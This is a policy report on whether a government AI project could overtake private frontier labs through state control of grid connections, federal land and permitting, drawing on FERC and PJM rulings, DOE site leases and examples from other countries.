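# State control over power, land and permits as an advantage for a public AI project

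## Why electricity, land and permits could decide who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few private companies, called frontier labs, train most of them in data centers that can use as much electricity as a large city. Building such a data center requires land, permits and power, and public bodies grant or influence nearly all of these.

A public AI project is an effort by one government, or several together, to build frontier AI. It would compete with the labs for chips, staff and electricity, but its sponsor would have powers that no company has. Governments lease public land, license reactors and regulate grids. In the United States, the president can also require manufacturers to fill defense orders first. A government might use these powers to put its own project ahead of the labs, or to hold the labs back.

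The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centers through satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic and Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the biggest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

### Power, energy and firm supply

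A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. It measures the rate at which energy is produced or used, so a campus that draws 1 GW all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours of energy. Capacity is the most that a power plant can deliver, or that a site can take, at one moment. Planners have to build enough capacity for the hottest afternoon, when a region can fall short even if it has plenty of energy over the year.

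Data center owners want to run expensive chips around the clock, so they usually ask for firm service, which the supplier guarantees. Under non-firm service, the grid operator can order the customer to cut its use when supply is short, which is called curtailment.

Published site sizes need careful interpretation. Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, the power their computing hardware needs. Cooling and other equipment add roughly 20 to 40 percent, so New Carlisle probably needs more than 1.2 GW in all. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Announced sizes can differ from its estimates by more than that. *AI First*, by Yau, Haugen and colleagues, lists Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 5 GW, while Epoch AI projects about 1.6 GW of IT power there in 2028.

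Power needs also depend on whether a lab is training a model or serving it. Training creates the model and ties up a very large number of chips on one job, while serving runs the finished model for users. Ben Della Rocca, who led the Biden White House's work on AI infrastructure, drew this distinction in ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview with three policy specialists. Della Rocca expected training to need gigawatt-scale sites and serving to need a wider network of possibly smaller ones. One campus can do both, so a lab short of power could protect its training for a while by serving fewer users, but it would lose revenue.

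### One campus, from farmland to first power

Suppose a developer wants to build a 1 GW campus on private farmland in the Midwest. The site is in the territory of PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia.

A developer can buy private land without an official's consent. The developer looks for several hundred acres near a high-voltage line and may pay for an option on the land before buying it, in case the site never gets power. On federal land, an agency would be the landlord, and the project would need a different set of approvals.

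Next, a county board or city council decides on zoning. It may have to reclassify the farmland for industrial use, and it can set conditions on noise, water and building height. Residents often speak at the hearings. Yau and colleagues count 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition helped to block or stall in 2025.

Environmental approvals depend on what the developer builds and where. Backup generators and on-site turbines usually need air permits, which state agencies mostly issue under the federal Clean Air Act. Filling wetlands can require a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) estimates takes roughly one and a half to two years. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of its own major decisions, so a private campus on private land may never trigger it. NEPA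 can apply if the campus needs a federal lease, a federally funded power project or a transmission line that requires federal approval. A full environmental impact statement under NEPA takes about four years on average.

Meanwhile, the developer asks the local utility for 1 GW of service. That makes the campus a large load, a single customer big enough to need its own grid study. Engineers at the utility and the grid operator model the network with the campus added, looking for lines that would overload at peak demand or when another line or a power plant fails. The study gives the developer a list of upgrades, a cost and a date. The request waits in an interconnection queue until the study is finished, and the queue's rules strongly affect the time to power, the wait from request to delivery.

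The campus also needs a substation, where large transformers lower the voltage of the incoming power. If the nearby lines are too weak, the utility has to build new ones, and a state commission or siting board usually approves the route. The White House put the average time for new transmission lines at four years.

The developer must also secure the electricity itself. In some states, a utility with its own power plants supplies the campus at rates the state utility commission approves. In others, the developer can buy from a competing supplier or sign a long contract with a plant owner. Any new plant must go through its own connection process. Generators that entered service in 2023 had waited a median of five years after requesting a connection, and more than 2,500 GW of generation and storage was waiting in connection queues when the White House wrote.

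Finally, the utility starts supplying power to the campus, often in stages. The service agreement sets how fast the campus may increase its demand and whether the supply is firm or can be interrupted.

Many of these steps can run in parallel, but getting power from the grid often takes longer than constructing the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that data centers take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW from the start of construction. A lab that has money, chips and a finished building may still be waiting for a power line or a power plant, so a government's influence over the queue for grid connections could matter.

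### Who holds the authority

No single US official controls this sequence. Local governments decide on land use. States regulate retail electricity sales and most decisions about power plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, though most of the Texas grid lies outside its authority. PJM is a private non-profit company that FERC regulates.

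A data center buys power as a retail customer but relies heavily on the interstate transmission system, so it falls partly under state and partly under federal authority. In June 2026, FERC found that the major grid operators' rules for connecting large loads appeared inadequate for data centers. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators did not act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). The decision stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

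PJM planned to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, saying that the curtailment rule intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed to study new loads and new generators together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

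The Department of Energy (DOE) approves very little for an ordinary campus on private land. It can propose rules to FERC but cannot make the commission adopt them. It has more leverage through the federal sites it owns and its emergency powers over electricity.

### The argument as a chain

The case for control of power as a route to the lead in AI has five steps:

1. Electricity for large data centers is scarce and will stay scarce for years.
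2. The state decides who gets it.
3. The state supplies the public project first.
4. The private labs cannot get enough power and stop growing.
5. The public project overtakes them.

There is good evidence that electricity is scarce. The White House cited a DOE finding that requests for 300 to 1,000 MW or more, with lead times of one to three years, were stretching local grids. It also cited a DOE forecast that data centers would rise from about 4.4 percent of US electricity use in 2023 to between 7 and 12 percent by 2028. But scarcity has not stopped the labs so far. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Part of that growth comes from better chips, which do more computing per megawatt.

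The idea that "the state" rations electricity is weaker, at least in the United States. A president who wanted to favor one project would have to work through or around county boards, state commissions and FERC. FERC's objection to the PJM plan also suggests that rules that treat one class of customer worse than another will face legal problems.

The last two steps depend on more than electricity. Labs can look for power off the grid or in other countries. A public project with a connected site would still have to fill it with servers. Epoch AI put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware. The project would also need people who know how to train a frontier model.

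### Preference and denial

A government could use its powers in two ways, with very different requirements. One is preference, which means giving the public project power, land or permits sooner than others get them. This works only if the government shortens the project's time to power enough to bring a campus into service while its size is still competitive, but it doesn't require stopping anyone else from building.

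Denial means withholding power, land or permits from private labs so that they cannot expand. It would have to apply in every state where a lab might build, cover power plants that labs build beside their own data centers, and address sites abroad. A single lab that evaded the restrictions could keep the lead. Denying new supply would also leave existing campuses running, so the public project would still have to outgrow them.

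The effect could still be large. If the doubling every seven months continued, a single lab held at its present size for two years would fall behind the trend by a factor of about eleven. Freezing every lab in the world would stop the trend, so the public project would only have to surpass the largest site already built.

If a region cannot add electricity supply for several years, giving the public project priority for a gigawatt means denying that gigawatt to another customer. That customer might be a frontier AI lab, but it might equally be a steelworks or a data center that has nothing to do with frontier AI.

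### Who wants government to use these powers

In *AI Requires Massive Allocations of Energy* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that government may have to put AI ahead of other electricity users. It bases this on one company's expectation that training a single model in 2028 would take 5 GW. CNAS names two tools: the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defense orders first, and DOE's power to override state decisions on transmission. This priority would go to AI as a whole, so private labs would gain the most, while other industries and households would lose out.

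The Climate and Community Institute, a left-leaning think tank, wants nearly the opposite. In a paper for the institute, Yau and colleagues call for "decommissioning excessive private data centers" and for publicly owned computing. A national economic and resource planning authority would direct investment, and a federal public power authority would prioritize socially useful electrification. Of the main positions, this comes closest to denial. But the institute rejects the AI race altogether, so it proposes public computing as a substitute for the frontier labs' ambitions, not as a rival frontier lab. The program also depends on new federal bodies with wide powers.

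Allies of the industry want the same tools to speed up private building. In the ChinaTalk interview, Arnab Datta and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors faster construction, proposed using the Defense Production Act to send turbines and transformers to AI data centers first and to shorten procedures on federal land. Fist argued that because private firms now develop the most powerful systems, the military will probably depend on models from private data centers. On that view, a government that held back the labs to favor a public project would also hold back its own suppliers. The Biden White House wanted power and permitting decisions to promote competition, which it contrasted with relying on national champions.

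CNAS and the Institute for Progress would use the state's powers over electricity, land and permits to help the labs. The Climate and Community Institute would use those powers against the labs, but without trying to overtake them. None of these proposals would have a government withhold these resources from the labs so that a public project can overtake them.

### The Genesis Mission beside one private campus

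The closest US equivalent to a public AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and assigned to the Department of Energy (DOE). Its goal is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page that has since been updated, describes a single system that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI. The mission's aim differs from training the most capable general model.

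In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the Genesis Mission, according to Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026). The mission's consortium then had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. By October the mission's first-year total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Even if DOE spent the whole $5 billion on data centers, it would get about 115 MW of server capacity at Epoch AI's figure for typical cost.

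The mission's first new supercomputer, Lux, went live in November 2026 (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It entered the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers at number 14 and is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between DOE and the chipmaker AMD (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). DOE's most powerful machines, El Capitan and Frontier, are older and ranked second and third in the June list (TOP500, 2026).

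According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, a much larger planned system, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips, which would make it the largest AI supercomputer in the DOE laboratories. An Nvidia executive quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* put its size at 200 MW. The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood has noted that it is unclear who is paying for Solstice and where it will be located.

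| System or campus | Sector | Power | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | DOE | 24.6 MW | TOP500 listing |
| El Capitan | DOE | 29.7 MW | TOP500 listing |
| Solstice | DOE, with Nvidia and Oracle | 200 MW | Planned size, from Tom's Hardware |
| Stargate Abilene | Private | 824 MW | IT capacity, Epoch AI estimate |
| Colossus 2 | Private | 946 MW | IT capacity, Epoch AI estimate |
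| New Carlisle | Private | 1,037 MW | IT capacity, Epoch AI estimate |

The gap is far too wide for the differences in what these figures measure to matter. New Carlisle has about 35 times the electrical power of El Capitan and five times what Nvidia plans for Solstice. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, eleven times the power planned for Solstice.

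The Genesis Mission also relies on the companies it would have to overtake. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into its consortium, as Wilkinson reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). If the government denied electricity to the labs among them, it could lose some of the computing that its own scientists now use.

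## Who gets connected to the grid first

A federal AI campus that needed 1 GW from the PJM grid would have to apply to the local utility, just as a private lab would. Government ownership would not move it up the queue. For that, the government would need a rule that puts its project ahead of other applicants, and in most of the country FERC would have to accept that rule.

### From application to energization

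PJM has no single queue for large loads. A developer applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines, usually the utility, and each owner has its own studies and requirements. PJM then plans for the effects on the wider network. In June 2026, FERC noted in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) that PJM's tariff, the document that sets its prices and terms of service, had no study procedures specific to large loads.

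The applicant pays a fee and a deposit towards the studies. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, charges applicants with large loads a non-refundable $10,000 and a $100,000 deposit, plus $200,000 if engineers have to simulate very fast electrical disturbances. These sums are small compared with the cost of a 1 GW campus, so a developer can afford to file for the same project in several places. Utilities then spend time studying campuses that nobody will build, while real projects wait.

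FERC thinks the study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. A project can still face a long wait after a quick study, and the study's estimates of cost and construction time do not bind the utility.

Next, the customer signs agreements to pay for upgrades. In November 2025, FERC approved such a contract between Amazon and the Pennsylvania utility PECO. These contracts often require financial security that covers the expected cost of serving the load for ten years, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). The utility then builds the upgrades. Better conductors and devices that redirect power flows can sometimes add capacity to existing lines within one to three years, which is faster than building a new line.

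At energization, the utility switches on the connection. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) requires equipment that lets the transmission operator disconnect a large load remotely. It also limits changes in demand to 20 MW a minute, so a 1 GW campus would need at least 50 minutes to go from idle to full power.

Power plants wait in a separate queue from data centers. A generator in PJM goes through an application phase, three rounds of study with a decision point in each, and a final negotiation. In the Midwest, the grid operator MISO had about 125 GW of generation and storage in its study cycles in November 2026, according to *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (Howland, 2026). A government could therefore move a data center to the front of the load queue and still lack a power plant to supply it. PJM's capacity auction for 2027/2028, which pays plants to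 be available, fell 6.6 GW short of the reliability requirement, according to an order on new power plants (FERC, 2026).

### How operators decide the order

Under the older first-come, first-served rule, the application date decides who gets connected first. This favors developers who file early, even if they have no site or customers. A public project that started late would join the back of the queue.

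Many grid operators have switched to handling generators' connection requests on a first-ready, first-served basis. PJM began its transition in July 2023, according to a January order from FERC (2026). It now studies requests in groups, and developers have to show progress and increase their deposits to stay in the queue. FERC wants similar tests for large loads. A federal project on government land could easily prove that it controls its site, but it might struggle to pay the rising deposits if Congress had not yet approved its budget.

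Other rules give faster connections to customers who accept interruptions. When a campus requests firm (uninterrupted) service, planners must assume that it will draw full power when the grid is under the most strain. If the customer agrees to cut its use at those times, the grid may need fewer upgrades before the campus can connect.

SPP has gone furthest with this approach. In January 2026, FERC approved SPP's fast track for large loads, which aims to decide on connection within 90 days. In June, FERC approved a non-firm service that SPP can offer for up to seven years while the customer waits for grid upgrades or secures its own supply. SPP also has a quicker study for a new power plant that serves only a large load no more than two substations away. FERC's December 2025 order on data centers beside power plants created comparable non-firm options in PJM.

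Any customer that meets the conditions can use these arrangements. A public project could get power sooner by installing batteries or paying for a new plant, but so could frontier labs, which have more money for both.

A rule that gives priority to projects the state names would be different, because competitors could not buy priority. The nearest US example is PJM's Expedited Interconnection Track for power plants. PJM will consider up to ten requests a year, each for a project of at least 250 MW that can start operating within three years. The developer needs full control of the site and a commitment from the state siting authority on the construction schedule. It must also put down $500,000 for studies, plus $15,000 per megawatt, which comes to $15 million for a 1 GW plant. PJM expects the process to take about ten months, and the track expires at the end of 2027.

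FERC approved PJM's expedited interconnection track because it would quickly add significant capacity to a system that is short of it, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). State officials can effectively keep a plant off the track by withholding their commitment, but they cannot admit one that fails the other tests. The track does not cover data centers.

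### DOE's proposal and FERC's six orders

In October 2025, DOE proposed that FERC take charge of connecting loads above 20 MW to the interstate transmission system, with faster studies for customers that agreed to curtailment. State regulators objected that FERC would be intruding on their jurisdiction. Many other commenters warned that a broad claim of federal authority would lead to lawsuits and delay, according to National Law Review's *FERC “Show Cause Orders” Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026).

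FERC chose a narrower course. On June 18, 2026, it issued separate orders to the six grid operators it regulates, telling each to defend its rules or change them. FERC claimed exclusive authority over how operators study transmission service for large loads. It left retail sales and the siting of data centers to the states, and said nothing final about the areas in between. FERC grouped the reforms under five headings:

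- application and study procedures, including alternatives to conventional grid upgrades
- protection against shifting costs to other customers, and clearer information on those costs
- co-location and behind-the-meter generation
- new transmission services for flexible large loads
- studies of generators that serve nearby or co-located large loads

None of these would rank customers by who owns them or what they compute. FERC also told operators to avoid disrupting existing commercial arrangements, so a lab that has already signed a connection agreement would have a strong argument against any new rule that moved it back in the queue.

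Under the curtailment plan in PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), new loads of 50 MW or more without enough generation of their own would have cut their use before other customers in a shortage, or switched to backup generators. PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for new large loads without their own supply, starting with the 2029/2030 auction.

FERC rejected both parts on October 9. It did accept PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such customers, as Troutman Energy Report notes. The registry would list the size, location and backup generation of every large load. A government would need this information to ration power among them, but PJM would have no new authority to do so.

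An earlier attempt to establish such authority also failed. In November 2025, PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM could turn away loads it could not serve reliably. The monitor wanted large loads to wait in a queue until enough generation and transmission were ready. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026, according to RTO Insider.

All six operators filed new proposals between November 13 and 19. PJM would study loads and generators together in one year, about half the time its current process takes, according to Gayed (2026), *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investment newsletter's account of the filings. Customers taking the faster, interruptible services would have to cut their power use within five minutes of being told to. PJM would suspend a customer for 120 days after one failure and end the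 service after a second.

MISO proposed a non-refundable application fee of $250,000 and would make customers pay for upgrades even if they never built the site. Four operators set prices at which they would automatically curtail non-firm loads, which Gayed gives as $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in New York and $250 in New England. At the lower prices, a campus could be interrupted on many ordinary days, which would make the service less attractive to an owner with billions of dollars of chips on site.

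Some customers doubt that PJM's joint study will help. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026), John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues that the study would slow connections for both generators and customers.

### Could a national security project go first?

Sections 205 and 206 of the Federal Power Act prohibit undue discrimination in interstate transmission service and wholesale sales. The word "undue" means that some differences in treatment are allowed. FERC and the courts generally ask whether two customers are in a similar situation and, if not, whether the difference between them justifies the difference in service.

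Under section 205, a utility or grid operator proposes new terms and has to show that they are just, reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. Under section 206, FERC can act on its own or on a complaint, but it can replace existing terms only after it or the complainant shows that they are unlawful.

PJM could therefore propose a class for national security projects under section 205. If it did not, FERC would have to find under section 206 that PJM's rules were unlawful without one. That finding would be hard to defend, since no grid operator is known to have such a class for data centers.

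There is some support for connecting a public AI project to the grid ahead of others. FERC has let SPP treat large loads as a separate category and let PJM move a few power plants ahead of others. Many companies and trade groups told FERC that connecting data centers quickly would serve national security. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act also allows DOE to designate facilities that are critical to defense and vulnerable to losing their outside power supply.

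But the categories FERC has approved depend on how a customer or power plant affects the grid. Large loads can disturb voltage and frequency, and PJM's fast track brings in capacity the region needs. A public 1 GW campus and a private one with the same equipment would put the same strain on the grid. FERC has already questioned a PJM rule that distinguished customers by whether they brought their own supply. A rule based on ownership would have even less to do with a customer's effect on the grid. In its own proposal, DOE asked for connections in a "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory manner."

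Defining the priority class by purpose would be easier to justify than defining it by ownership. If priority went to work essential to defense, a government campus could qualify, but so could a private lab that trained models for the military. The rule would then help some of the companies that the public project was supposed to overtake.

A narrow priority rule would probably have the best chance of succeeding. DOE could certify projects against published criteria, with a limit on their combined size, and each project could pay for its own grid upgrades. The grid operator could offer interim service to anyone it delayed. Leaving aside DOE's emergency powers, a general preference for government data centers would probably fail.

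The government might have more freedom on grids it owns. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, runs most of the high-voltage network in the Pacific Northwest. The June orders do not cover it, and it is rewriting its own connection rules, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads* (2026). Sections 205 and 206 mostly do not apply to Bonneville, though FERC can require it to offer others transmission service comparable to what it provides itself. Federal law already gives public bodies and cooperatives preference when Bonneville sells power. A federal project there would still need spare capacity, and local public utilities would have strong claims to the same electricity.

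The government also has firmer authority over generators than over loads. According to White & Case, FERC chairman Laura Swett said that connecting generators to the interstate grid is squarely a federal responsibility. A grid operator might find it easier to justify fast-tracking a power plant that would serve a public campus than fast-tracking the campus itself, provided the plant also helped the wider grid.

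### Where governments choose more openly

Most of Texas lies outside FERC's authority over transmission, so the state legislature can set its own rules. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to new loads of 75 MW or more. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Large loads that connect after 2025 must be able to cut their power use when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders blackouts to protect the system.

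The Texas law treats public and private data centers alike, but it shows that a legislature can require one class of customer to be curtailed first, which PJM could not do through FERC. Texas could pass another law giving priority to a public AI project. A president who wanted that priority would have to persuade the state or turn to federal emergency powers.

Britain has gone further by deciding which kinds of projects to connect. In 2025, its publicly owned National Energy System Operator reordered a queue of more than 700 GW of generation and storage projects, giving priority to those that were both ready and needed under the government's energy plan. It selected about 283 GW in December. A solar farm that was ready to build could still lose its place if its region had enough solar power.

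That reform selected projects by technology and location, so private developers won most of the capacity. In November 2025, the government announced plans to speed up grid connections for data centers in AI Growth Zones, areas it selects for AI infrastructure. Britain could give a public project an advantage by putting it in one of these zones, but private data centers there would benefit too.

Ireland uses connection rules to restrict data centers as a group. Data centers took about a fifth of the country's electricity by 2023, and new connections around Dublin had largely stopped. In December 2025, the energy regulator began allowing new sites again if they provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. Over time, they must also meet 80 percent of their annual use from additional Irish renewable power. Large companies can afford to meet these conditions, so a connection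 policy intended to hold back the labs could leave the richest ones best able to expand.

The Dutch rules come closest to ranking customers by public value. In 2024, the regulator ACM allowed network operators in congested areas to give priority first to projects that relieve congestion, then to public safety, including defense, and then to basic needs such as housing and education. An ordinary data center comes after all of them. Judging by these rules, a regulator can give security priority in a connection queue if it publishes the categories in advance. A public AI project would still have to show that it belonged with the armed forces and emergency services, because state ownership alone would not give it priority.

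### A 1 GW public project at the front

The effect of priority depends on how fast the grid can add capacity. Suppose a utility can serve another 500 MW of firm demand each year. Five customers are waiting, and the public project is last. Assume that each customer gets full service once the utility has added enough capacity for it and everyone ahead of it, and that any customer's own construction takes less time than the wait.

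| Customer | Size | Full service in the original order | Full service with the public project first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | 250 MW | 0.5 years | 2.5 years | 2 years later |
| Frontier lab | 1,000 MW | 2.5 years | 4.5 years | 2 years later |
| Cloud data center | 500 MW | 3.5 years | 5.5 years | 2 years later |
| Chip factory | 250 MW | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years later |
| Public project | 1,000 MW | 6 years | 2 years | 4 years sooner |

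Priority connects the public project to the grid four years sooner, but the project still waits two years because the utility has to add the capacity. Each of the four customers it passes is delayed by two years, since the project takes 1,000 MW and the utility adds 500 MW a year. Only one of those customers is a frontier lab.

The same project would cause a shorter delay in a larger area. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030. If it could add supply at that pace and spread the delay across the whole region, a 1 GW project would delay other customers by just over two months. The network does not allow that much sharing, since a line in New Jersey cannot relieve a substation in Ohio. The utility AES Ohio expects more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032. If it connected roughly 0.9 GW a year, a 1 GW public campus there would delay the customers behind it by a little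 over a year.

The public project would save less time if some customers already had signed contracts. If the steelworks and the frontier lab had them and the project could pass only the other two customers, it would get full service after 4.5 years, saving 1.5 years instead of four. The cloud data center and the chip factory would each still be delayed by two years, but the lab would not be delayed.

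A real queue can also cause longer delays than this steady model predicts. In a system that studies projects in groups, a project that loses its place may have to wait for the next group. The nuclear company Oklo said that missing one PJM study cycle would delay its 750 MW project in Virginia by at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*). If rushing to connect a public data center displaced a power plant in this way, less power could be available to everyone, including the public project.

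The frontier lab could start using its chips before firm service arrived by taking non-firm service, but it would have to pause some work or run backup power when the grid was short of power. In SPP, it could use non-firm service for up to seven years, much longer than its two-year delay in the example.

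## Public land and faster permits

A president can give federal land to a public AI project without the consent of FERC, a state utility commission or a county board. DOE and the armed forces hold large sites, some with heavy power lines and guarded perimeters. Since 2025 they have been offering parts of these sites for AI data centers, and so far they have chosen only private companies as tenants.

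### What a federal site offers

A developer on a DOE site deals with a single landlord and may not be subject to local zoning, while one on private land may have to buy from several owners and then get a county board's approval. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause generally makes federal facilities immune from state permitting, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. Congress can waive that immunity and has done so in the Clean Air Act, so a federal data center with its own gas turbines would still need air permits.

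The immunity would probably help a public project more than a private one. A data center that DOE owns and runs is a federal facility, while a company on leased land has a weaker claim to immunity. For example, Title 10 of the U.S. Code allows state and local governments to tax a tenant's interest in leased military land.

Old industrial sites can also have useful infrastructure. Paducah, a former uranium enrichment site in Kentucky, has transmission capacity, water and fiber connections. It could support up to 3 GW of generation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. But existing transmission lines are rarely enough for the largest campuses. At Portsmouth in Ohio, the developer has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet (2026).

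Some sites offer little beyond the land. DOE made about 100,000 acres available at Idaho National Laboratory, but developers there get no access to the lab's internal power network, its water rights or a fiber connection, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. They have to buy water rights on the open market and find their own electricity.

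### What the landlord requires

Leasing federal land is a federal decision, so NEPA applies, and historic preservation and hazardous waste laws can apply too. DOE offers its land "as is, where is", and the tenant must eventually decommission what it builds. Contamination can last longer than the lease. DOE expects to finish cleaning up Paducah in 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

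DOE leases unneeded land at closing sites under the Hall Amendment, part of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. A lease can run for ten years and be renewed for longer if the energy secretary finds that this serves national security or the public interest. DOE may charge less than the market rent, or accept services instead of cash. It must first consult the Environmental Protection Agency or the state on whether the land is safe to lease.

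Tenants on military land must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind, and the military can revoke the lease at any time unless it waives that right. The law also bars the military from leasing the property back for more than $500,000 a year. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the typical cost according to Epoch AI, that sum would buy about 11 kilowatts of server capacity. The Pentagon therefore could not lease back a frontier-scale data center from its tenant, although it could buy computing under a separate contract.

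Tenants also risk losing their leases under a later administration. In 2026 the Interior Department paid offshore wind developers about $2.7 billion to give up nine federal lease areas, and seven states have sued to challenge the payments. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* points out that DOE's data center tenants have less protection than the wind developers, because no statute sets what DOE would owe for taking a site back. A public project on DOE's own land would not depend on a lease, but a new president or Congress could still cancel it.

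### Three ways to shorten environmental review

The quickest form of environmental review is a categorical exclusion, which covers types of action that an agency has decided do not normally have significant environmental effects. An excluded action needs no environmental impact statement. In November 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) used its exclusion for property transfers to lease 189 acres at Portsmouth (*Categorical Exclusion Determination Form*, 2025). DOE had to confirm that there were no extraordinary circumstances and that it had not split up a larger project to qualify for the exclusion. Opponents might contest the claim about splitting in court, since the 189 acres are part of a much bigger campus.

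A programmatic review takes longer at first because the agency studies a whole area or type of project, but later reviews then need to cover only what is specific to each site. This suits a government that plans several campuses on land it already knows well. In Idaho, for example, DOE has already done extensive site studies for new reactors.

Under FAST-41, a 2015 law, the federal Permitting Council coordinates the agencies involved in a large project on a public timetable, so that their reviews can run in parallel. The law does not remove any legal requirement (Data Center Frontier, *Build Fast, Pay Your Way*, 2026). To qualify on the grounds that the Portsmouth developer cited, a project must need a NEPA review, cost more than $200 million and be ineligible for a shorter review process.

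FAST-41 does little to favor a public project, because private projects can use it on private land. In April 2026 a campus owned by QTS, a private company, became the first data center it covered. Categorical exclusions are more useful for favoring a public project, since DOE decides which of its own leases and construction projects to submit for them, but the exclusions cannot speed up a state's approval of a power line.

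### What became of the 16 sites

In April 2025 DOE listed 16 sites where companies might build data centers, and it aimed to have data centers running at selected sites by the end of 2027. That July it chose four sites to offer first: Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Portsmouth has advanced the furthest, though it was not among the four.

| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Status |
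|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 GW | 189 acres leased; first building planned for 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Developer chosen July 2026; final agreements pending |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease talks announced July 2026 |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None named | Not set | Applications closed November 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | DOE turned down proposals, August 2026 |

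SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, plans 17 buildings at Portsmouth between 2028 and 2032. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease 8 GW of IT capacity for 20 years, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). But SB Energy had no operating data centers when it filed to go public that summer, and it warned investors that the project might be late or never finished.

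Most of the Portsmouth campus is on private land. SB Energy's FAST-41 application, *Portsmouth Data Center*, describes a complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the DOE site. By those figures, the 189 federal acres are about one-fifteenth of the total.

The federal parcel may still save time. SB Energy leased it for the first building, according to *SB Energy* in the trade directory Baxtel. The private land needs a wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the company applied for one in May 2026. If the Corps takes the usual one and a half to two years, it will decide between late 2027 and mid-2028.

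The government could gain more influence at Portsmouth through electricity than through land. It will own the 9.2 GW gas plant planned beside the campus, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). SB Energy said in the filing that the gas plants had not yet been financed or contracted.

At Paducah, the investment firm Brookfield is to build and run a 1.8 GW campus on about 785 acres. The power company NextEra would add 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) reports more than $100 billion in private investment and an expected end of construction in 2031. According to a fact sheet from the developers' Paducah American Energy Hub (2026), the data center could open as early as 2028, but the gas plant would open no earlier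 than 2032. If both dates hold, the campus would need power from the grid for about four years, because batteries only store electricity.

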